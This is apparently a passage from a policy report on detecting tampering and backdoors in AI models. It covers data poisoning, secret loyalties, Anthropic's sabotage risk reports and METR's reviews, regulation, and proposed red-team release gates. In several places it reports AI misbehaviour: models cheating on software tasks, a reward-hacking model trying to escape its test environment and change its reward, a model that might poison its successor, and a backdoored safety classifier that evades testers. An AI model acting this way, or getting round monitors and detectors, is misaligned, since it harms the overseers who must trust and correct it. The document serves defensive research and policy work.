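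File scans and security logs can reveal tampering even when the model behaves normally. A scan can find malicious instructions in a file before anyone loads it, and logs can show that an intruder reached a dataset or training script. Neither can show what a model learned from data that arrived through normal channels. For example, logs record no break-in when an outsider posts poisoned text on the web, because the outsider never enters the developer's systems.

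Attackers who disclose their tampering can expose behaviour that nobody else would think to test, as the DeepSeek claim supposedly did. But this depends on the attacker wanting credit, and people who want credit may exaggerate what they achieved. Someone working for a hostile government would normally keep quiet.

In these cases, no data filter, backdoor scanner or blind audit was the first to find a learned backdoor in a production model. The DeepSeek case is the only one that may involve learned behaviour, and its discoverers already knew which name to type. This does not prove that detectors fail in practice, because a scanner cannot find a backdoor in a model that has none, and a developer that found one before release might fix it without telling anyone.

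The short delays in the table are also a poor guide to how long a hidden attack could go unnoticed. In Banerjee and Aarne's fictional scenario, researchers discover a backdoored coding assistant nine months after it comes into widespread use. That figure cannot be checked against the real cases, because none of them involved a proven backdoor of that kind.

### Why few known cases do not mean few cases

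An incident becomes public only if someone notices it, recognises it as tampering and discloses it. Suppose the chances of these steps are 20%, 50% and 50%, each given the previous one. The probability r that an incident becomes public is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%. On average, there would be 19 unreported incidents for every reported one.

Even no reports at all would be weak evidence when r is small. If N attacks have happened and each becomes public independently with probability r, the chance that none does is

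(1 − r)^N.

The table shows how many attacks could have happened with at least a 5% chance that the public would have heard of none:

| Chance that an attack becomes public | Number of attacks |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 5% | 58 |
| 1% | 298 |

Nobody knows r for learned backdoors. It is probably much lower than for crashed training runs or strange replies on a social network, so the known cases overrepresent attacks that are easy to notice. They also overrepresent attacks that someone made public. ByteDance had dismissed its intern about two months before it publicly confirmed the case, which might never have come out if nobody had posted about it. A website can remove a poisoned dataset and count how many people downloaded it, but it usually cannot tell which models they trained with it.

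The same reasoning does not support the claim that hidden backdoors are common. Reports would be lacking if attackers rarely tried, but also if they often succeeded unnoticed. The people who compromised PyTorch's nightly build took keys, which suggests that ordinary theft is sometimes more attractive than changing a model. But one group's choice is weak evidence of what a government or an insider would do if they wanted lasting influence over an AI system.

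Researchers could learn more by scanning a random sample of released models and investigating every alarm. Suppose a scanner detects 88% of backdoors with fixed replies, as Microsoft's did, and finds none in 1,000 models. Researchers could then be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.34% of released models contain such a backdoor, since 3/(0.88 × 1,000) is about 0.0034. This assumes that the scanner detects real backdoors as well as it detects those its developers planted. Researchers couldn't use the result to estimate how many models have a secret loyalty, because nobody has measured how often the scanner would find one.

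## What developers and regulators check before release

Large AI companies test a model's abilities and behavior before releasing it, and usually publish some of the results in a document called a system card. Most of this testing concerns dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic also publishes reports on whether its models might sabotage the company's work, and these deal directly with poisoned training data.

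### A model that poisons its successor

The *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2025), finished in October, examines nine ways Claude Opus 4 could contribute to a later catastrophe. The fourth is poisoning the training data of future models. Anthropic uses Claude to generate data, so a model with aims of its own could give its successor a backdoor, a hidden goal that appears only in certain situations.

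Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, makes almost the same case. In both reports, the model would have to add enough poison to change its successor, keep each example too subtle to serve as proof, and keep the total amount of suspicious data too small to prompt an investigation. Anthropic gives three reasons for thinking that this is unlikely to happen, and rates the strength of each. Both reports exclude threats in which people intentionally cause the harm, but some of the reasons would also apply to a human attacker:

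| Reason | Anthropic's rating | Use against a human attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests found almost no sign that Claude wants to make its successor misaligned and deceptive | Strong | None, because the motive is the attacker's |
| Automatic filters cover much of the training data, and staff spot-check it | Moderate | Some |
| The poison would also have to get past future audits, which should be better | Weak | Some, if the audits improve before the poisoned model's release |

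The strongest reason is therefore no help against an insider or a hostile government.

Anthropic adds that a single lapse by the model would not be enough for an attack, which needs much more data than one conversation can produce. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents would be a lot for one conversation, but not for an automated pipeline that generates training data. Anthropic also notes that the model could get around this limit by planting a malicious system prompt in a widely used internal tool, and it relies on its safeguards against other kinds of sabotage to prevent that.

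Anthropic also expects that poison too subtle to detect "would struggle to compete with ordinary training" on clean data. The experiments on training data give this mixed support. Souly and colleagues' attack worked despite plenty of clean data, but it used obvious gibberish. Draganov and colleagues used harmless-looking poison, and its success depended on its share of the data. Neither experiment shows that a little harmless-looking poison can still work amid a lot of clean data.

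The data review is the part of the case closest to a tampering check. Anthropic expects to catch most attempts to add flagrantly harmful examples to fine-tuning data, and attempts to add large amounts of suspicious data at any stage of training, but says this isn't enough to rule out the risk. The February report gives no detection rates for the filters, and Anthropic has removed some details about them to protect its intellectual property.

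### What Anthropic says about deliberate backdoors

In the February report, Anthropic says it expects narrow behaviours produced by intentional data poisoning, such as backdoors, to be "especially difficult to catch", and that it knows of no way to rule out bad behaviour in situations it has not tested. The rest of the report's argument assumes that Claude may have rare faults of this kind. Anthropic also says it cannot definitively rule out sabotage of the training process, which could make a new model behave very differently from a similar predecessor.

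Anthropic thought its other safeguards might work less well against a model with an undetected backdoor than against one that went wrong by accident, because a skilled attacker could use the poisoning to teach the model which actions to take and how to coordinate them. It was particularly worried about government use, because it saw little of that use and so could not easily create realistic tests. Anthropic had seen no successful attack of this kind and thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed.

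Code review is the relevant check for algorithm poisoning. A person must review every change before it enters Anthropic's shared code. Claude also reviews each change but cannot block it. Anthropic says it reviews security-related code much more consistently than early-stage research code, so an altered loss calculation in a research script could get less scrutiny than a change to the login system.

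Anthropic also monitors at least 10% of most employees' prompts to its coding tool, Claude Code. If each harmful action had an independent 10% chance of being sampled, the sample would include at least one of 20 such actions 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88), but it would miss a single action 90% of the time. This supports Anthropic's view that attacks requiring many separate actions are easier to catch, provided that the monitoring identifies the sampled actions as harmful.

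Anthropic says nearly every newly fine-tuned model needs a fresh audit before wide use. It exempts updates that use less than 5% of the original fine-tuning compute if it has good reason to expect no substantial change in behaviour. The second condition matters because a backdoor can need very little training, as Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks showed.

According to the pilot report, no decision under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk, depended on the report. Anthropic published the February report shortly after it launched Opus 4.6, so the published version could not have determined whether the model was released either, although the company had completed the tests behind it before the launch.

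### METR's disagreements

METR reviewed the February report with access to the unredacted text and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree that the overall risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. They "mostly agree" that the risk from poisoned successors was small, but find significant problems with the reasoning.

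METR's main objection was to the strongest reason in Anthropic's case, that Claude has no motive. Anthropic based this conclusion on its alignment assessment, a set of tests for harmful goals and behaviour. METR thought the tests were not sensitive enough, because Claude might recognise many of the artificial scenarios and behave better in them. METR also knew of bad behaviour that the assessment had missed. For example, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's software tasks, compared with 5 for the previous model, though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

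METR also questioned the claim that subtly poisoned data would have difficulty overcoming the effect of clean data, saying the claim was not obviously true and the report did not explain the reasoning behind it. METR considered this a minor issue and dropped it after Anthropic revised the report in March, but its objection to the alignment assessment remained.

METR said it was more confident in its overall conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such a record is useful evidence about whether a model misbehaves on its own initiative, but much weaker evidence about whether it has a planted backdoor, because the attacker may not have used the trigger yet.

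Some of METR's recommendations would also help against tampering. METR advised Anthropic to monitor close to 100% of Claude Code use, test its own code review by attacking it, and use several different language models for important reviews. If Claude alone checks the data and code that will produce the next Claude, a backdoor in the current one could let more poisoned data or code through.

Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review, although the only redaction reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how the company had changed its training. METR assessed Anthropic's arguments and evidence but did not report searching the training data for poison.

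### What Anthropic later found in its own pipeline

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) included the sabotage analysis in a wider assessment of the company's activities. Anthropic planned to publish an update every three to six months. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out the company's safety goals and plans, so anything it contains about data integrity is a goal rather than a condition of release.

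The next edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), states that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low, a claim the sabotage reports did not make. That phrase would cover a backdoor planted by a person. The section on this risk fits on one page of a misalignment assessment more than fifty pages long. Anthropic lists as a limitation that some context-specific misbehaviour may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Its overall rating of the misalignment risk rose from very low to low, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

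The August report also disclosed a failure in the systems through which contractors rate Claude's answers. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026), a setting meant only for internal use had switched off the filters for biological weapons and the logging of their alerts for eleven months. The failure affected about 50,000 contractors and 133 million exchanges. Outside suppliers recruited the contractors, and many of these suppliers had checks too weak to stop even an unsophisticated malicious applicant.

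Anthropic was concerned that a contractor could have got dangerous information from the model. People who rate answers can also influence training, so weak vetting could let in someone who wants to poison the ratings. According to iXBT, the February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check all the affected exchanges for dangerous biological content. The model flagged 1,197 exchanges, or about nine in every million. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly worrying misuse. A developer can therefore use a language model to check a very large set of conversations and get few enough flagged exchanges for people to read. However, dangerous biology is easier to describe to a model than an unknown planted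 behaviour, and the number of exchanges flagged does not show how many the model missed.

Anthropic also had a copy of Claude Mythos 5 review the misalignment section, with access to much of the company's internal messages, confidential documents and code. The model's review described the section as honest and broadly accurate, but criticized one passage as more reassuring than the full record justified, because a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed to exclude a collection of alignment research. Anthropic already knew which documents it wanted to exclude, and unidentified poisoned data would be harder to keep out.

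The review made a useful admission public, but it could not serve as independent evidence that nobody had tampered with Mythos 5, because Mythos 5 was the reviewer.

According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), Anthropic also reviewed the tasks it uses to train Claude by reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for success. It froze changes to these tasks for about a month in April 2026 and found that more than 10% of those in use were broken, misconfigured or open to reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task properly. Anthropic then trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed reward hacking. In simulations, that model tried to escape its test environment, attack other systems and change its own reward calculation.

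These faults were accidental, but they would make sabotage harder to spot. If a saboteur added a task that rewarded cheating, a reviewer who found it would have little reason to suspect an attack, because many other tasks already rewarded cheating by mistake.

### What a company's own report can establish

A published report puts a company's specific statements on record, so other people can compare them with later events. It became obvious that the February report had left out the contractor platforms only because the August report described what had gone wrong there. Admissions are also fairly credible, since Anthropic gains little by saying that its filters miss some of the data.

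Reassuring statements need more support. The statement "we spot-check this data regularly" doesn't specify how many examples staff read, what they looked for, or whether an insider chose the sample. A report's writers may also be unaware of a failure. Anthropic's engineers believed their biological filters were working, but the setting that disabled the filters also stopped the logs that could have revealed the problem.

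An outside reviewer helps most when it can inspect the underlying records. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test the company's argument but not the records behind it. Anthropic again had the right to veto or redact the review, and made no redactions. Since METR agreed to that review, Anthropic has announced broader access for independent evaluators, and METR expects different terms in future.

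### Release conditions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses severe risks by setting conditions according to what a model can do. The company tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, hacking, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" level in one of these categories, which do not include tampering, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it.

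A framework of this kind can easily miss a backdoor, because the poisoned and clean versions of a coding assistant may have exactly the same abilities. OpenAI also requires a risk to be measurable, among other criteria, before tracking it, and secret loyalties would be hard to measure.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI added requirements for the training process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and again before wider release. The review covers whether the model behaves as intended and whether the surrounding safeguards are strong enough for its abilities. OpenAI has paused training and held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

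OpenAI says it now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, a measure that also closes a possible route for poisoning. It also has its strongest models test whether they can reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from, as earlier agents had done through a package store.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend using AI agents and manual review to clean up training datasets, and keeping records of agents' actions in write-once storage. The dataset review is meant to stop models from learning to cheat, but it might also expose deliberate poisoning. The records would help investigators of both accidents and attacks.

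OpenAI presents these practices as steps towards a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI called the idea an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to formalise the practices, so data review was a goal at that point. The guidelines did not cover pre-training.

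The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also relies mainly on capability thresholds, which cover weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research. It has a separate approach to models that might undermine human control. None of the thresholds concerns tampering, and the security measures are mainly meant to prevent theft of the model weights.

### Laws, standards and guidance

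Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning. The Act uses "model poisoning" to mean manipulation of pre-trained components that go into a system. Providers must show that a high-risk system meets these requirements before selling it. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

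High-risk uses include deciding who gets a loan, so the bank's classifier in Goldwasser and colleagues' example would fall under Article 15, but a general coding assistant normally would not. For most of the listed uses, including credit scoring, the provider does the assessment itself. The article sets no detection rate, and no test of the finished model could meet one if the backdoor is cryptographically undetectable. A provider could still control who changes the data, code and random numbers.

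These duties have not yet taken effect. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that a new law had postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to test those models and protect them against cyberattacks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary EU code of practice published in July 2025. The code's measures against insiders include checking training data for signs of tampering, which addresses the threat to a company that trains its own models more directly than Article 15 does.

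China has the most specific numerical rules for training data. Its 2024 standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, has providers check their data in two ways:

- People read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must pass.
- Keyword searches and classifiers check at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

Providers must also reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. They include the results in the safety assessment they submit when registering a public service.

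These thresholds target unlawful content, such as material that the government considers subversive, and would be almost useless against a backdoor. If an attacker hid 250 poisoned documents among 87 billion, a random sample of 4,000 would have about a 1 in 87,000 chance of including any of them. The larger sample would contain about 25, but the keywords and classifiers aren't designed to detect poison. Even if every check detected all the poison in its sample, the data would still pass, because the rules allow up to 4% of the items to fail.

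California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. The largest developers must publish their approach to catastrophic risk, including how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes, and report certain safety incidents to the state. A developer that breaks its own published rules can face a fine of up to $1 million. The law does not require a particular test for backdoors, and it covers weight tampering more explicitly than poisoned data.

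US and UK security agencies have published voluntary advice. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and its partners recommend recording where data came from and using digital signatures to reveal unauthorised changes. The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) tells developers to record how they obtained public training data, because they will probably discover poison only after training, if at all. It also asks them to publish hashes of the model components they share. These measures help developers investigate poisoning later and do not depend on detecting it before release.

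### Who checks what

The table compares the main checks. The last column shows whether data integrity or backdoor detection is a condition of release, a goal or practice without a fixed pass mark, or absent.

| Who checks | What they check | Access | Consequence of failure | Role of tampering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Much of the training data, shared code and the model's behaviour | Full | May restrict, modify or withdraw the model | Practice, with no published pass mark |
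| METR, for Anthropic | The company's arguments and evidence | Unredacted report and answers to questions | Publishes its disagreements, unless Anthropic vetoes them | Part of the review, but METR cannot block a release |
| OpenAI | Behaviour, containment and monitoring at each stage | Full | The model does not advance | Data review is a goal for reinforcement learning |
| Google DeepMind | Dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them | Full | Delays deployment until safeguards are adequate | No tampering threshold |
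| Provider or outside assessor under Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Measures against data and model poisoning in high-risk systems | Technical records and the system | No lawful sale, and possible fines | Condition from December 2027, where appropriate |
| Provider or outside assessor under China's standard | Samples of training data and model outputs | Training data and the model | Must correct the problem before registration | Condition for unlawful content, not for backdoors |
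| California | Published safety framework and incident reports | Documents from the developer | Fines | Must describe how it protects weights, with no backdoor test |
| Developers following US and UK advice | Data sources, signatures and hashes | Full | None under the advice itself | Voluntary practice |

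## The case for holding back capabilities until tampering can be detected

Nobody appears to have published a proposal that developers should hold back new capabilities until they can detect tampering, though a few authors come close. Hughes and colleagues call it imperative that defenders can detect backdoors before deployment, but their paper offers a benchmark and no rule about releases. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* asks developers to test whether their models favour particular people, and to give nobody, including executives, unchecked access to the training pipeline. It doesn't say what a developer should do with a finished model if those tests are too weak.

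The case below is therefore a reconstruction. It starts from the if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky explained in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay deployment or development if the safeguards aren't ready. Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer could offer such a model only in a form that reliably prevents even a determined person from getting that help. Because capability tests are imprecise, the developer can leave a margin and act when a model seems to be approaching the capability.

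A version for tampering might read: if a model could do serious damage under an attacker's control, its developer must first show that it can detect tampering with such models at a stated rate. Ordinary capability tests can show whether the condition applies without anyone having to find a backdoor, because a backdoored model usually has the same abilities as a clean one. Outsiders can test the developer's detection methods on other models with deliberately planted backdoors.

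OpenAI followed a commitment of this kind in August 2026, when it slowed work on its Astra model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, and that doubt was enough to require stronger safeguards under its own framework. The same standard would be unworkable for tampering, because no developer can rule out a backdoor, so a commitment on tampering has to specify a detection rate.

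Karnofsky also warns that if-then commitments suit discrete catastrophes better than harms that build up over many small incidents. They work well for a backdoor that disables a power grid, but badly for a slight political slant spread over millions of conversations.

### Reasons to wait

Every user of a model is exposed to whatever an attacker planted in it. In Banerjee and Aarne's fictional scenario of a backdoored coding assistant, AI writes about 95% of new code at leading US technology companies. By the time researchers discover the backdoor, nobody can tell the safe code from the flawed code. Switching off the assistant doesn't fix the code it has already written, so organisations have to rewrite all of it.

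A developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw the model. Copies remain on other people's computers, and some of those people will have built new models from them. A company that keeps its weights private and sells access online can withdraw a model quickly, so it has less reason to delay release.

The possible harm also grows with capability. Forethought thinks data poisoning could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research, because a secretly loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. In a May 2026 post, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee names two other thresholds, superhuman persuasion and control of robots or other physical systems, though he considers the persuasion threshold speculative. He expects attackers to wait until AI can automate AI research. These arguments support holding back the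 most capable models until tampering can be detected, but give little reason to delay weaker ones.

The last reason is that detection methods take time to develop. Forethought notes that if research shows defenders need a record of all training data, companies may have to start building systems to keep one well before the danger arrives. But a delay helps only if someone uses it to work on detection. Karnofsky hopes that companies would compete to build better safeguards if they could not release their best models without them. Without such a rule, companies seem to be under pressure to release models with less testing. Some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time to study models before release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

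### What staged release has been used for

Developers have held models back before, but for reasons other than tampering. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four steps over nine months. *Staged release*, a post that quotes OpenAI's report, gives the sizes as 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. In May OpenAI also published sample outputs from all four versions, partly so that people could learn to recognise machine-written text, which is a different problem from detecting tampering with a model.

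Each step released a different model, so users who found nothing wrong with the smallest one would have learned little about whether somebody had altered the weights of the largest. Poison in their shared training data might have shown up earlier, but only if the small model was capable of the planted behaviour.

The term has since become vaguer and can mean releasing a weaker version first, starting with a few users, or leaving out functions such as fine-tuning. *Staged release* questions whether this adds much when each new model is only slightly better than the last and the company tests and monitors it well. It adds more when the tests are poor, as they are for backdoors.

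Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations early access so that they could repair their software before such abilities became widely available. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on 24 February and had still not released it publicly four months later. Neither this release nor GPT-2's depended on anyone being able to detect tampering.

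Early access could expose a backdoor by luck. If an attacker targets one of 10,000 organisations and the developer gives early access to 50 chosen at random, there is a 0.5% chance that the target is among them. Large companies and government agencies are more likely targets than most organisations, so a group like Glasswing's would be more likely to include the target. The target would still have to notice something, and an attacker who controls the trigger can wait to use it until the restrictions end.

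The post *Proposal* recommends making Glasswing a standard and having each organisation with early access report regularly on whether it considers the model safe. Over time, the reports would show whose judgement is reliable, and approval might later require a large majority of these organisations. They could also look for tampering if the developer let them inspect the weights. A commenter objects that such schemes concentrate power, because the organisations a developer trusts are mostly powerful already. If the model has a secret loyalty, the person or group it serves might also be one of the trusted testers.

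### How much a passing result is worth

Suppose attackers have tampered with 1% of the models that reach a gate. The developer's detector flags 90% of those models and 5% of clean ones. If p is the share of tampered models, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the chance that a model which passes is nevertheless tampered with is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

With these figures, that is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.9405), or about 0.11%. Now suppose the attackers know the detector and design their tampering to evade it, so that it catches only 20%. The table compares the two cases for 10,000 models, of which 100 are tampered with:

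| | 90% detection | 20% detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tampered models flagged | 90 | 20 |
| Tampered models that pass | 10 | 80 |
| Clean models flagged | 495 | 495 |
| Chance that a model which passes is tampered with | 0.11% | 0.84% |
| Chance that a flagged model is tampered with | 15% | 4% |

Against attackers who know the detector, the gate reduces the risk only from 1% to 0.84%, yet it still stops 495 clean models. A developer could truthfully say that a model that passed was more than 99% likely to be clean, but that likelihood was already 99% before the test. The gate should therefore require a minimum detection rate, measured against attackers who have studied the detector. An alarm should lead to an investigation rather than an automatic ban, because most flagged models are clean in both cases.

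The same figures give a rough idea of when waiting is worthwhile. If a delay allowed the developer to raise detection from 20% to 90%, the risk from a model that passes would fall by about 0.74 percentage points. Counting only expected losses, the delay is worthwhile if a tampered model would do more than about 136 times as much harm as waiting. If attackers tamper with one model in 1,000 instead of one in 100, it would have to do nearly 1,400 times as much. That could be true of a model that runs critical infrastructure, but it is hard to believe for one that writes advertising copy. Nobody knows the real value of p, so the calculation cannot settle the question for any actual model.

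### A gate that somebody could test

Forethought describes three levels of protection against poisoning, which it calls Plans A, B and C:

| The company | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audits the trained model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prevents anyone from swapping the deployed model or its prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data | Yes | No | No |

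Forethought suspects frontier companies are currently at Plan C. Under Plan C, fine-tuning a separate copy of the model to be secretly loyal and swapping it for the audited one would be easier for an attacker than poisoning. Better scanners would not help, because the model they examined would not be the one people use. A release gate would therefore have to require at least Plan B.

Forethought expects Plan B to be insufficient in the long run and recommends it only as a stopgap while companies build the records for Plan A. It thinks companies will more likely than not have reached Plan A by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, since very capable AI would speed up the engineering. That guess assumes companies will make the work a priority as well as be able to do it.

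To find out whether a given plan works, Forethought proposes a contest between a red team that plants behaviour and a blue team that tries to detect it:

1. The blue team gets the access it would have under the chosen plan, and fixes its best current methods.
2. The red team tries to plant the most worrying behaviour it can without the blue team finding or removing it.
3. If the red team fails, it gets more help. It might be allowed to add more poison, practise against the blue team's methods, or inspect the model partway through training.
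4. When the red team succeeds, it fixes its attack, and the blue team looks for a better defence.
5. If the blue team still cannot win reliably, it gets extra protection, such as keeping its methods secret, and the contest starts again.

Forethought designed this loop for research and set no pass mark. A regulator or a company could turn it into a gate by adding a final round with new attackers, a mixture of tampered and clean models, and a pass mark chosen in advance. If the blue team found all of 29 independently planted backdoors, the organisers could be 95% confident that its detection rate against attacks of that kind was above 90%, since 0.9^29 is just under 5%. To show with the same confidence that its detection rate was above 99%, the team would have to find all of 299 backdoors. To show that its false positive rate was below 5%, it would have to examine 59 clean models without a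 false alarm.

No developer will train 88 frontier models from scratch for a test, so the red team would have to fine-tune copies of one model, and would learn much less about poison in pre-training data. Banerjee and Aarne don't know how to run an exercise on pre-training. Later training might remove the planted behaviour, and if it didn't, the developer might have to start again at enormous cost. Banerjee and Aarne suggest using isolated computers and replicas of the training pipeline, though they aren't sure this is realistic enough.

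Developers may also tune their detectors to the test. If a company knows that the red team tends to plant insecure code, it can build a detector that finds only insecure code and still pass. Changing the red team and its attacks for every test would make this harder. Banerjee and Aarne would also classify the results to keep them from attackers and share only anonymised lessons between companies, so the public would have to trust that a company had passed.

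### The exercises already on offer

Two policy proposals could provide such tests, although neither would stop a release if the blue team lost. Both are modelled on Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise in which a US National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The weaknesses it exposed led to the creation of an organisation that eventually became US Cyber Command.

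Banerjee and Aarne propose dividing the work between intelligence agencies and private security firms. The agencies would try to break into the systems that hold training data and run training, while the firms would assume an attacker already had access and try to plant behaviour in the model. The firms would begin with full access and knowledge of the defences, then lose these advantages round by round until the blue team could stop them. Forethought's loop works in the opposite direction, but both would give a rough estimate of how much protection a defender needs. The programme would begin with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three in its second year. By the third year, the government could require companies with large federal contracts to take part, though this would not require them to pass.

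The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes a $250 million pilot run by a new AI Security Office under the Commerce and Defense departments. Red teams would test how leading companies select data and carry out the later stages of training, and blue teams would assess existing tools and identify gaps. The institute argues that competing companies cannot each spare enough specialists to build these tools alone. It presents the plan as a way to improve security without slowing companies with regulation, so adding a release gate would probably weaken some of its political appeal.

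A government that decided when new capabilities could be released might have reasons to overlook some secret loyalties in a model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret loyalties in government AI* points out that every US institution positioned to evaluate frontier models is in the executive branch. Military experts have good reason to look for a backdoor planted by a foreign power, but nobody in the executive branch has the same incentive to check whether a model favours the executive branch. An independent auditor would need access to the models and legal protection from both the government and the AI company.

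### If no detector is ever good enough

Theoretical results suggest that the condition might never be met. If it required certainty that a model had not been tampered with, cryptographic backdoors alone would make it impossible to meet. A condition that requires a certain detection rate against a specified kind of attacker can be met, but the rate may stay low for secret loyalties, where auditors who didn't know the beneficiary's name have found almost nothing. A permanent ban on new capabilities would also block many useful and harmless models.

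Forethought's research programme offers a way round this by letting the blue team win without detecting the poison, if its controls stop the deployed model from doing harm. A gate with the same rule would let a developer release a model it could not fully check, provided the developer limited the model to narrow tasks, isolated it from important systems and monitored it. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach AI control and consider it the least developed of the defences they review.

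Such controls need protection too. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to put a backdoor into a classifier that screens a model's conversations for dangerous content. The classifier lost so little of its normal robustness that testers could miss the change. An attacker able to tamper with both the model and its monitor could therefore get past a gate that accepts monitoring as a substitute for detection. Limits on what the model can physically access would still hold, but they make the model less useful, and nobody can enforce them once the weights are public.

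A developer could also set a date for reviewing the condition. If two years of funded work had not raised the detection rate, it would be hard to justify further delay by arguing that the tools need time. The developer would then have to justify keeping the most dangerous uses closed by the size of the possible harm.

### Scanners, records or both

A gate can require a scan of the finished model, a record of how the developer made it, or both. The best choice depends on how the attacker got in. Suppose that in half of 100 tampered models, the poison was in data that the company recorded and believed to be clean. In the other half, somebody made a change that was missing from the records. Suppose too that checking the records, including replay of part of the training, exposes 90% of the unrecorded changes and none of the recorded poison. If the two kinds of check fail independently, this many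 tampered models get through:

| Gate | Scanner detects 90% | Scanner detects 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scanner only | 10 | 80 |
| Records only | 55 | 55 |
| Both | 5 or 6 | 44 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why a gate shouldn't rely on a scanner that attackers can study. When the scanner's detection rate drops to 20%, records alone catch more tampered models than the scanner does. Even the combined gate misses nearly half of the tampered models, almost all of them poisoned through recorded data. The records would still help investigators find that poison later.

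The check also has to cover everything the developer ships. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack hidden in the files shipped with a model. Only a signature on the complete bundle, including the wrapper code, the metadata and the list of released components, covered those files.

Requiring all of this for every model would be wasteful. A gate scaled to the stakes might look like this:

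| Use | Possible condition |
| --- | --- |
| Online chatbot that cannot take actions | Plan B, a signed bundle and a scan |
| Published weights of a highly capable model | Plan A and a scan, because nobody can recall the model |
| Agents that write code for banks, utilities or government | Plan A and a passed exercise against attackers who know the detector |
| Models that help to build their successors | The same, before the company starts using them internally |

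The strength of the red team could also vary. Banerjee and Aarne want voluntary US standards that define protection by the attacker it must withstand. One level covers criminal groups and insiders, with about ten experienced people and up to $1 million. The next covers ordinary operations by capable foreign intelligence agencies, with about 100 people working for a year. A coding assistant for small businesses might have to pass at the lower level, and one for defence contractors would have to pass at the higher level.

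### Models that never leave the company

Holding a model back from public release does not restrict how the company uses it internally. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that the delay could make matters worse. Companies use their newest models to develop the next ones, so an internal model with a hidden goal can shape its successors long before anyone considers releasing them. Meanwhile, the public sees only older models, so outside researchers and governments know less about what the newest ones can do. The post recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

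Its author holds this view tentatively and is mainly concerned with AI systems that develop bad goals by accident or help a small group seize power. The argument applies to tampering too, but the benefit of public scrutiny depends on the kind of tampering. Users noticed Grok consulting Elon Musk's views because they could ask it political questions. Public use is less likely to reveal behavior triggered only by a particular password, since millions of users might never type it.

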